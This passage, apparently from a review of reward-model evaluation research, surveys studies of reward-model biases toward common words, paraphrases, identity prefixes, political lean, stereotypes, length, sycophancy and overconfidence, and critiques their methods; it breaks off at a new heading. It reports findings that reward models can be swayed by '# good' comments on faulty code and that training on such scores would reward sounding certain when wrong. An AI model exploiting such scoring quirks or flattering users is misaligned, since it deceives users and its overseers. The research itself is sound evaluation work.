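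| Question | Frequency alone | With sentiment held constant |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst" | 7 | 8 |

The adjustment moved the counts in the expected direction. Common words had an advantage for "best" and "greatest" partly because they were more positive. For "worst", being positive was a handicap, and removing it made the advantage of common words easier to see. After the adjustment, the evidence for this advantage is clear for "worst" but rather weak for "best", where eight of the ten models no longer passed the test. The difference between 2 models for "best" and 5 for "greatest", which mean nearly the same thing, also suggests that the counts are fragile. A small change in slope can move a model across the p < 0.05 line, and the counts don't show how large the slopes are.

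The researchers liken the result to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. They suspect that the base model's knowledge of which words are common carries over into the reward model. This is plausible, but people may also prefer common words, in which case the reward model learned a real preference from their judgments. A common word may also be a clearer one-word answer than a rare one. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking raters to choose between common and rare words of similar meaning, then checking whether the reward model favours the common word more often than the raters do.

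### Fifty-four versions of one question

Three questions are too few to rule out an accident of phrasing. For their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues therefore built 54 templates by varying three parts of the question:

- the adjective: "greatest", "best" or "most good" in the positive frame, and "worst", "most terrible" or "most bad" in the negative frame
- the scope: "ever", "of all time" or "in the world"
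- the request for brevity: "in one word", "in a single word" or "Please answer in one word only."

Every combination appears once, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 positive templates and 27 negative ones. If a model ranks "freedom" above "love" in 26 of the 27 positive templates, the exact wording is unlikely to be the reason, but if it does so in only 14, it probably has no preference between them. The negative templates then test whether the ranking reverses. In the statistical analysis, the researchers gave each template its own term so that a quirk of one wording would not be mistaken for a difference between models.

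Comparing the two frames separated results that looked alike in the positive frame. Models built on Llama and models built on Gemma ranked words for agency (individual achievement and freedom) and communion (relationships with others) differently, and this difference reversed in the negative frame, as it should if the rankings reflect what the models value. They also ranked words for authority, loyalty and sanctity differently, but that difference went in the same direction in both frames. A model family that ranks "loyalty" relatively high as both the greatest thing and the worst thing may just favour that kind of word.

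The templates cover a narrow range, though. All 54 are requests for a single word naming an extreme, and few people would write "most good". None is about what a person should aim for in life, or which of two jobs to take. Agreement across the templates rules out an accident of wording within this kind of question, but it is little evidence about whether the same ranking would appear in a conversation about careers.

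### Rewording ordinary prompts

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on ordinary prompts. They altered items from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then measured how far accuracy fell. Six of the seven conventional reward models they tested are also among the ten that Christian and colleagues searched.

For the paraphrase test, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reworded the prompt and both responses. Accuracy fell from 90% to 76% for Ray2333's 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model, the one that ranked "freedom" first. It fell from 83% to 68% for Skywork's large Gemma-based model and from 88% to 80% for InternLM2-20B. By contrast, putting spaces around punctuation lowered these models' accuracy by no more than about two points.

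A fall from 90% to 76% means that at least 14% of the verdicts changed from right to wrong. The paraphrasing model may have caused some of these changes by altering the meaning or removing the flaw that made a response worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond some small manual checks, they had no strict guarantee that the rewordings were equivalent. They also reworded the responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewording the question. *Poolwise* (2026) isolates this effect better by keeping each response fixed and scoring it under three rewordings of its prompt. Even then, changes in the scores matter only if they change how the responses rank.

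In one of reWordBench's cruder alterations, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct Python code and "# good" to every line of the faulty code. Comments don't affect what a program does, but the accuracy of Ray2333's 3-billion-parameter model fell from 96% to 10%. When both versions carried "# bad", accuracy was still 90%. Adding comments did little harm, so the words "good" and "bad" must have driven the scores. A reward model that reacts this strongly to evaluative words may also react to them in a one-word answer, whatever the word refers to.

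*RMGAP* (2026) varies both the wording of a prompt and the style it asks for. Each item has four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model writes a prompt asking for that style, then paraphrases the prompt twice. The reward model should prefer the response in the requested style, however the prompt is worded. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer reward model, averaged 70% accuracy, so it often failed to prefer the requested style.

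Judges that give their verdict in words have the same weakness. The score of Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge fell from 92% to 82% in Wu and colleagues' paraphrase test. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to such judges and found that agreement between the resulting verdicts ranged from 0.0 to 0.7 (Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though the wordings were nearly identical in meaning by an automatic measure. The default instructions ranked first of five in only 5% to 24% of resamples, compared with 20% expected by chance.

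Training can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues paraphrased each response y as ỹ and trained a reward model on human ratings s with the loss

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where the second term penalises different scores for the two versions and α sets the strength of the penalty. On the Chat items, the loss of accuracy under paraphrase shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4. On Chat Hard, it barely moved, from 6.6 to 6.4. Accuracy on the unaltered Chat items fell by about three points. The researchers also tried paraphrasing the prompts in training, but this worked less well in early experiments. In any case, a penalty for inconsistency makes scores steadier without making them right. A model could learn to undervalue the name of a minority group equally in every paraphrase.

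### Adding a statement of identity

A few words about the speaker can also change the scores. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added short statements such as "I am a woman." before responses. The abstract calls these query prefixes, but in the experiments they precede the answer, so they describe the person answering, not the person asking. The researchers trained their own reward models, which take both responses as input together. The training datasets included legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes used as the measure of preference.

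They first gave the same answer two different prefixes and counted how often each version won. An unbiased model would pick each version half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose "I am a woman." over no prefix 98.8% of the time, and over "I am a man." about 90% of the time. The comparison with no prefix probably exaggerates the role of gender, because "I am a man." also beat no prefix about 93% of the time. Any personal opening may make an answer look more like the ones people upvoted on Reddit.

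A win rate of 90% could come from tiny differences in score, since the answers were otherwise identical. Kumar and colleagues therefore attached the prefixes to answers of different quality. Without prefixes, the model picked the better answer 79% of the time. Accuracy fell by 18 points when the worse answer had the prefix "I am a woman." and the better one had none. It fell by 9 points when the better answer had "I am a man." and the worse one had "I am a woman." The prefixes could therefore override real differences in quality. In a dataset of questions about human resources, the same pairing of man and woman lowered accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

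Which prefixes a model favoured depended on its training data. Models trained on the Reddit datasets consistently favoured "I am a woman." and mostly favoured "I am black." over the other racial prefixes. Models trained on Anthropic's dataset, in which machines wrote the responses, preferred having no gender prefix and tended to favour "I am white." over "I am black." It is odd for an assistant to claim to be a man or a woman, which may explain the preference for no gender prefix but not the difference between the racial prefixes.

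As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training example with randomly chosen prefixes and left the preferred answer unchanged. The prefixes then had much less effect on accuracy, and the models came to favour answers without a prefix. Training on racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training on gender prefixes did.

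## Comparing scores with human opinions and moral judgments

The probes described so far compare a reward model with itself or with other reward models. They can show that two models rank "freedom" differently, but not that either ranks it wrongly. To show that a reward model undervalues something, researchers need a record of human judgment from outside its training data. Some have used votes on a website, and others have used opinion surveys or tests with agreed answers. The people in these sources weren't judging quite the same thing that the model scores, so when they disagree with the model, the disagreement may come from that difference.

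### Votes on 7,530 Wikipedia topics

EloEverything is a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics, with pictures, and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" The site turns their votes into Elo ratings. Arpad Elo developed these ratings for chess players, and they work much like Bradley-Terry scores.

Christian and colleagues collected the site's data in January 2025, which comprised 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users. Their paper gives the number of topics as 7,530 in one place and 7,350 in another. The first figure must be right, because each comparison involves two topics, and 2 × 1,805,124 / 7,530 gives about 479.4 comparisons per topic, the average they report. With 7,350 topics, it would be 491. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons, but the rapper Mac Miller appeared in only six, so his position is close to guesswork.

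The researchers then gave the ten reward models from their token search the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had each model score every topic as an answer. Kendall's τ between a model's ranking and the voters' ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. At 0.29, a model and the voters put about 64% of pairs of topics in the same order. The average between two models was 0.55, so the models' rankings were more like one another than like the voters' ranking.

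It is hard to say whether 0.29 is low. The natural comparison is how well one half of the voters predicts the other half, but individual users' votes are not available. Christian and colleagues also warn that the users are unlikely to be a representative sample and have no incentive to answer truthfully. A gap between the models and these voters therefore does not show that the models differ from people in general.

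These are some of the largest disagreements that the researchers discuss:

| Topic | Rank among voters | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue nature and technology, perhaps because they learn about the world from text alone. The evidence for nature is thin. A rank of 320 out of 7,530 is still in the top 5%, and any topic picked for being near the top of one list will usually sit lower on another that only partly agrees with it. The voters also seem to have judged importance, since hardly anyone would call gravity "great" in the way that love is great. The models' favourites were mostly things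 like "Unconditional love", which five of them ranked first. (One of the others chose "Sports bra".)

The results for sexual topics and for "Black people" are harder to dismiss, because these topics fall from near the top of the voters' list to well down the models' lists. Some of the drop still depends on wording, since the voters put "Sex" and "Human sexual activity" within 25 places of each other, while the models put them almost 3,900 places apart. The low rank of "Black people" is consistent with the low token scores for words for minority groups, and this comparison has a human baseline, which the token search lacked. Christian and colleagues again suspect that harmlessness training is the cause.

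Agreement was weak at both ends of the list, with a τ of 0.19 among the voters' top 100 topics and 0.08 among their bottom 100. The voters ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. This fits the earlier finding that the models distinguish less finely among bad answers than among good ones.

### Political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had already compared reward models' scores for opposing political views in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, with instructions to keep each pair similar in style and length. The researchers divided the difference between the two sides' average scores by the standard deviation to remove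 the effect of each model's scale.

All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider in larger models, but three models with different training data are weak evidence about the effect of size. The left lean was strong on climate change and animal rights, but right-leaning statements scored slightly higher on taxation.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether training for truthfulness could produce such a lean. They trained new reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, starting from three sizes of Pythia, a family of pretrained language models with public training data. The datasets contained little political content (about 2% of one and under 1% of the others), and the researchers removed what they found. Even so, left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. To check whether writing style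 was responsible, the researchers also trained a crude model that used only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on one dataset but showed no clear relationship to it on the other three, and the cause remains unknown.

This method treats equal scores for left- and right-leaning statements as neutral, which is reasonable for taxes but less so for climate change. If a right-leaning statement on climate is also less accurate, a reward model that rewards accuracy should score it lower, and the part of the gap this explains isn't bias. Comparing scores with the opinions of real groups avoids having to define a neutral point.

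### Turning scores into survey answers

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with human opinions from two sources. OpinionQA contains 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. PRISM contains conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback on language models' responses. All seven reward models date from 2023, so they are older than most of those discussed so far. One of them, UltraRM, was also in Fulay and colleagues' study.

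For each question q, Yang gave the reward model the question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer, and repeated this for every choice. A softmax then turned the scores into an opinion distribution:

P(choice a | q) = exp(r(q, a)) / Σ exp(r(q, c)), summed over all choices c

The free constant for each question cancels. With two choices, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the result can be read as the share of raters who would pick each answer as the best response. This is not quite the same as the share who hold the opinion, because a rater may believe that robots will take over their job and still prefer an assistant that says "probably not".

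Yang then compared this distribution with the answers of a group of people:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / largest possible distance]

An alignment of 1 means the distributions are identical. For OpinionQA, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, so "very good" counts as closer to "somewhat good" than to "very bad". For PRISM, whose answers have no natural order, Yang used the Jensen-Shannon distance.

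Alignment with all PRISM respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia-based models. Alignment varied more between models than between demographic groups. Yang suggests that more capable models might achieve better alignment, but differences in the scale of the models' scores could produce the same variation. The table gives the alignment of four invented reward models when 40% of respondents choose the first of four ordered answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth.

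| Order of the model's scores | Gap between neighbouring scores | Alignment (Wasserstein) | Alignment (Jensen-Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as the respondents' | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| same as the respondents' | 1 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| same as the respondents' | 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| reversed | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The last model ranks every answer in the wrong order, yet it matches public opinion more closely than the third model, which ranks them all correctly. This happens because small gaps between scores give a nearly even distribution, which is never very far from that of a divided public, while large gaps put almost all the probability on one answer.

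Real models differ enough in scale for this to matter. For the "greatest thing" question, one Skywork model's token scores were more than a hundred times as spread out as ArmoRM's, according to Christian and colleagues' figures. Yang doesn't report the score ranges of the seven models, so the example shows only that scale could explain the differences in alignment. Fitting one scaling factor per model before the softmax would show how much of the difference remains after correcting for scale.

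### Which groups come out closest

Yang puts more weight on the order of the groups within each model, which is less sensitive to scale. On OpinionQA, the models ordered the groups similarly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship.

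Some of these figures rest on very few groups. Citizenship has only two, so any two models either agree completely (1) or disagree completely (−1). The average of 0.05 means that five of the seven models order the groups one way and two order them the other way, so 11 of the 21 pairs of models agree and 10 disagree. For sex, the average of 0.43 means a six-to-one split. On PRISM, the correlations within each characteristic ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, so the stable order appears mainly in the American surveys.

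The models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also closely matched people with incomes below $30,000 and people who identified with a party other than the main ones. They matched people with more extreme political views and some religious groups less closely. This pattern doesn't look much like the left-leaning tendency that Fulay and colleagues found, but the two findings are compatible. A model can score a left-leaning statement above its right-leaning counterpart and still have an overall spread of answers closest to that of a politically mixed group.

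Yang argues that if the models had independent preferences, all groups would have similar average ranks. That doesn't follow, because some groups are more divided than others. A model whose scores are nearly equal gives each of four answers about 25%. Its alignment is 0.93 with a group that splits 30/30/20/20 and 0.68 with one that splits 60/30/5/5, whatever the question is about. Seven such models would all align better with the first group, even if their preferences had nothing in common. This could explain the poor results for people with strong political views, since such groups probably agree more among themselves. One could check by calculating each group's alignment with a perfectly even distribution and seeing whether the order of the groups stays the same.

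Yang also tried to bring the models' scores closer to the real survey answers of 180 groups by describing a group member in the prompt. One version gave a short biography, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third put a survey question and its answer before the real question. None of the three worked reliably. Their effects on alignment were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better with no description. Reward models' training data probably includes few examples that ask them to stand in for a particular person.

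### Stereotypes

Opinion surveys have no correct answers, but researchers have built other tests that label one answer as a stereotype. Each BBQ item describes a situation and asks a question with three possible answers. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The first version gives no further evidence, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds that the Christian confessed.

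Yang found no common pattern across the seven models. UltraRM, Starling and LLM-Blender did well, Beaver and a model based on DeBERTa tended towards the stereotyped answer, and the two Pythia-based models tended towards "unknown". Beaver never gave "unknown" the highest score. When Yang left that option out, Beaver scored the stereotyped answer higher in 50% of the items where the evidence supported it and in 60% of those where the evidence contradicted it. Beaver made such poor use of the evidence that we can't learn much about stereotypes from its scores.

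A similar problem appeared with StereoSet, which gives a context such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and three continuations: one that is a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is irrelevant. Three of Yang's models chose each type about equally often. Their even split between the stereotype and its opposite doesn't show that they are fair, because they chose the irrelevant continuation about as often.

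Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore focused on five models with high RewardBench scores and checked the patterns in a pool of 27. Sixteen of these are dedicated reward models, and the other eleven are trained language models that the researchers scored through the implicit reward. On StereoSet, they compared the stereotype with its opposite and reported log-odds, which are zero when each wins half the time and positive when the opposite wins more often. Four of the five models had average log-odds close to zero or slightly negative, which looks nearly neutral. The results behind these averages vary widely, as those for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model show. The counts in the third column are calculated from the reported log-odds.

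| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Pairs in which the opposite of the stereotype scored higher | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 88 (36%) | −0.560 |
| Profession | 827 | 349 (42%) | −0.315 |
| Race | 976 | 558 (57%) | +0.289 |
| Religion | 78 | 47 (60%) | +0.416 |
| All | 2,123 | 1,042 (49%) | −0.037 |

The total is balanced only because this dataset has more items about race than about gender. With different proportions, the same model would have had a clear bias in one direction or the other. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured stereotypes about professions, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either case. For race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven its opposite.

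Winogender, the pronoun test mentioned earlier, gave different results. It uses sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash". ArmoRM scored male and female versions almost equally, so it looked the least biased of the five models, but it had the strongest tendency towards gender stereotypes on StereoSet. The tests measure different things, so a model can score "he" and "she" equally across many occupations and still score a stereotyped description of a woman above an unexpected one.

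Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that avoiding stereotypes could mean choosing irrelevant sentences. When the models chose between a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an irrelevant one, four of the five chose the stereotyped sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56%.

But that result depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers had given the model the context sentence with no instruction, so it wasn't clear that the next message should continue the text. When they added a request to continue it with one more sentence, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs. It also switched from avoiding stereotypes overall to slightly favouring them. Across the 16 dedicated reward models, avoiding stereotypes was correlated with choosing irrelevant sentences (ρ = 0.63), so the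 tradeoff may still be real for other models, but this comparison used the prompt without the instruction.

Verdicts on Winogender were even less stable. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of them. Changing only the batch size, which should affect nothing but rounding errors, changed 2% to 20% of them.

### What a high benchmark rank predicts

Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each result with the models' RewardBench scores. Besides the bias tests, they used three tests with labelled answers. Gretel's safety dataset pairs safe and unsafe responses, Moral Stories pairs an action that follows a social norm with one that breaks it, and ETHICS covers five areas of moral reasoning. The table gives rank correlations with RewardBench for the 24 models with published scores, then for the 13 dedicated reward models among them.

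| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS accuracy | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Moral Stories accuracy | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Gretel safety accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding stereotypes overall | 0.14 | 0.74 |

For someone choosing a reward model, the second column matters more. The strong correlations for ethics and moral norms in the first column arise partly because trained language models tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on both RewardBench and these tests. Among the dedicated models, neither correlation is statistically significant. The correlations for race and religion are stronger among the dedicated models, but across all 24 models they disappear when the comparison is limited to models that share a base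 model. A high rank may therefore mostly indicate a newer base model. For gender, a better rank gives no assurance of a better result in either column.

Even the leading models' rankings varied from test to test. Of the five models the researchers studied closely, INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score but wasn't the best on any of the three labelled tests.

### From 39% to nearly 100% on moral common sense

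The five models scored between 70% and 75% overall on ETHICS, but as with StereoSet, the average combined very different results. All five scored at least 93% on judging character traits and at least 83% on justice, but between 42% and 56% on judging which of two situations is more pleasant, which the dataset calls utilitarianism. INF-ORM-70B scored 48% on common sense about right and wrong, slightly worse than guessing.

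About half the pairs in the commonsense test compared unrelated stories. The researchers had paired neighbouring items with opposite labels. This works for the short items, which come in nearly identical versions, such as (to invent an example) returning a lost wallet and keeping it. But the dataset also contains long Reddit posts that have no such partner. When the researchers kept only 954 proper pairs, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy fell to 39.4%.

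The prompt was the larger problem. The user's message was "Is the following action morally acceptable." and the assistant's reply was the story itself. An assistant should answer that question with a yes or a no, so the model was comparing two bad replies. The researchers changed the user's message to "Describe, in the first person, an action that is morally acceptable," which made the acceptable story a good reply and left the other a bad one. On the same 954 pairs, accuracy rose from 0.394 to 0.996. The other four models reached at least 0.959.

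The first result was statistically significant. With 954 pairs, 39.4% is more than six standard errors below chance if the pairs are independent. Someone who saw only that figure could have reported, with a very small p-value, that a leading reward model prefers wrongdoing. That conclusion would wrongly treat the scores as moral judgments. A significance test can't catch this mistake, because the model did score the unacceptable stories higher.

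The better prompt doesn't reveal the model's values either. It asks for an acceptable action, so high accuracy shows that the model can recognise one when the user wants it. A model with no tendency towards good conduct could do just as well. Asking for an unacceptable action would help to show whether the model favours good conduct or just favours what the user requests. If it then preferred the unacceptable actions just as reliably, the test would be measuring how well it follows instructions.

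Moral Stories comes closer to measuring what a model values because its prompts don't include an instruction to behave well. Each prompt gives only a situation and an aim. In one, a man wants to brush his teeth but can find only his partner's toothbrush. The five models scored the response that followed the norm higher in 88% to 95% of cases. But each response also includes what happens next. When the man buys a new toothbrush, a colleague compliments him on his teeth, and when he borrows his partner's, she ends the relationship. A model that simply scored happy endings higher could also do well, so researchers should remove the consequences before treating the result as evidence of moral values.

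A low score means that a response is a poor reply to a particular prompt, which may have causes other than disapproval of what the response describes. This caution also applies to "Black people" on EloEverything, because the voters chose between two topics, while the models scored the phrase on its own as an answer to the "greatest" question. Hardly any noun for a group of people fits that question. A closer comparison would ask the model the website's own question, naming two topics in the prompt and scoring each as the answer. If "Black people" still lost to topics that the voters ranked far below it, and "White people" did not, the case for a harmful bias would be much stronger.

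## Response pairs that differ in one feature

A controlled pair consists of two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one feature. Winogender's pronoun sentences and the identity prefixes from Kumar et al. are examples. These pairs are easy to make because the feature is a single word or a short sentence.

Length, vagueness and flattery are harder, since they run through a whole response. A tempting shortcut is to collect existing answers and compare averages:

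naive difference = average score of long answers − average score of short answers

Comparing the scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length. People who write long answers may also take more care over facts, spelling and layout, so the difference in scores may include the effects of these too. The long and short answers may also respond to different prompts, in which case their scores aren't comparable. Collecting more data wouldn't fix either problem.

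What researchers want to know is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

where y(1) is a response with the feature and y(0) is the same response without it. A dataset contains only one of the two, so somebody has to write the other.

### Rewriting a response twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite responses, with instructions such as to make an answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o also makes unrequested changes. For example, it nearly always corrects typos. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and these other changes.

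The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) adds a second rewrite that reverses the first. It then compares the scores of the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original's. Since GPT-4o has tidied both versions, the effect of the tidying should cancel out.

Suppose a reward model gives every answer a base score of 1.0, plus 0.3 if it is long and 1.0 if it has no typos. Answers A and B respond to the same prompt, and the rewriter always fixes typos.

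| Version | Answer A (long, no typos) | Answer B (short, with typos) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Rewritten to the opposite length | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten back to its first length | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The naive difference is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3, more than four times the true effect of length. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.3 for A and 1.3 for B, an average of 0.8. RATE compares the last two rows and gets the correct value, 0.3, for both answers.

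The same thing happens with real scores. One answer from ELI5, a dataset of explanations from Reddit, described the controls of shooting games in careless lower-case prose. ArmoRM scored it 0.117, a longer rewrite 0.155, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Lengthening seems to add 0.038 when the rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.007 when the two tidy rewrites are compared. Reber and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen examples from this test. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With RATE, it scores higher in five, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight examples are far too few for an estimate, but they show how much of the apparent effect of length can come from typos and formatting.

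In the full results, the naive estimates for length were also much larger than RATE's, and the researchers suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. They also looked at OffsetBias, a reward model that the company NCSOFT built to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX. By RATE's measure, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity.

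The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effects add to the effect of the feature, so that fixing a typo is worth as much in a long answer as in a short one. The first assumption can fail when the feature is length. Suppose that the rewriter in the example adds a useful summary, worth 0.4, whenever it lengthens an answer and drops the summary whenever it shortens one. RATE then estimates the effect of length at 0.7 for both answers, although length alone is still worth 0.3.

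Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they knew the right answer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while RATE's stayed near zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length, and RATE's estimate was again close to zero. These tests show that RATE deals well with rewrites that tidy the text. They are less informative about rewrites that add content, because a sentiment classifier shouldn't score a text higher for including a useful summary.

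### Five features, and what people prefer

A reward model that scores lists above paragraphs may have learned that people like lists. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by asking people to judge the same controlled pairs as the reward models. The pairs covered five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

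The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature and then rewrote it again to remove it. As in RATE, the two rewritten versions formed the pair.

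(The paper's appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, word for word. This is presumably a copying error, because that instruction would have left the lists in place.)

Three people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, judged each pair and could call it a tie, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness required expertise, so the judges were three of the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

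Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the pairs with four reward models that had learned from Skywork's preference data. They used two measures:

- skew: the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher
- miscalibration: the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions

The ideal skew is the skew of human choices, not 50%. The table gives averages over the four reward models. The upper limit for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4% across the five features.

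| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | at most about 44% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | a little below people's | about 50% | about 41% |

Structure has by far the largest skew of the five features but the lowest miscalibration, because people chose the structured version about as often as the models scored it higher. The models scored the version with jargon higher in slightly less than half of pairs, but people rejected it in about four out of five, which shows that the models don't penalize jargon as people do.

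The low miscalibration for structure is only slightly better than chance would produce, though. Two judges who each independently picked the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19% of pairs, and the models did only slightly better. The models favor lists, as people generally do, but there is little evidence that they identify when a list is unsuitable. For jargon, two independent judges with the rates in the table would disagree on about 48% of pairs, and the models did no better.

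Which people the models are compared with also matters. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. The reward models' 47.5% is closer to the raters' figure than to the 20.9% among Prolific participants. The models may have learned their raters' preferences fairly well. Alternatively, jargon in ordinary answers may come with real expertise, which the raters rewarded, while jargon that GPT-4o adds on request does not.

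The human votes are noisy as well. The researchers report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, compared with about 57% for vagueness. Three people voting at random would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if ties are possible. Three different voters could have reversed many of the majorities on length, and some of the miscalibration must come from this noise.

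GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which give their verdicts in words, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The ordinary reward models did not choose it more often than people did.

### Old and new biases in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and an older one based on DeBERTa. Most of their tests use questions with a known answer, so a model that scores a wrong answer above the right one has clearly made a mistake.

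| Bias | Already known in reward models? | Does a linear correction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | yes | yes |
| Overconfidence | yes | yes |
| Sycophancy | yes | no |
| Position of an answer in a list | no | yes, in three of the five models |
| Style of particular language models | no | no |

The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477. A model that rewards only correctness should score each correct version above the wrong answer equally often. The DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer models did worse, so padding could make a correct answer score below a shorter wrong one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

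The overconfidence test adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for sounding certain when it is wrong.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the response, by having the user suggest an answer. They kept only the questions that a model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

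Some of this may not be sycophancy. When the user suggested the correct answer, the DeBERTa model chose it only 60% of the time, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly before. Agreeing with the user can't explain those errors. The model was close to chance on the mathematics problems, so many of its earlier correct answers may have been luck, and any change to the prompt would have made some of them wrong. The stronger models chose the correct suggestion in 84% to nearly 100% of cases, so luck probably explains less of their results.

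Position bias is well known in language models that answer multiple-choice questions, but Fein and colleagues say nobody had studied it in reward models. Moving the correct answer among the options changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

The finding about style is weaker. The researchers measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under each of ten language models, relative to the other models, and correlated this with the reward scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Because the responses are not controlled pairs, one that resembles a Qwen model's writing may also be a better response. Comparing naturally long answers with short ones has the same weakness.

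### Can a correction remove one valuation and leave the rest?

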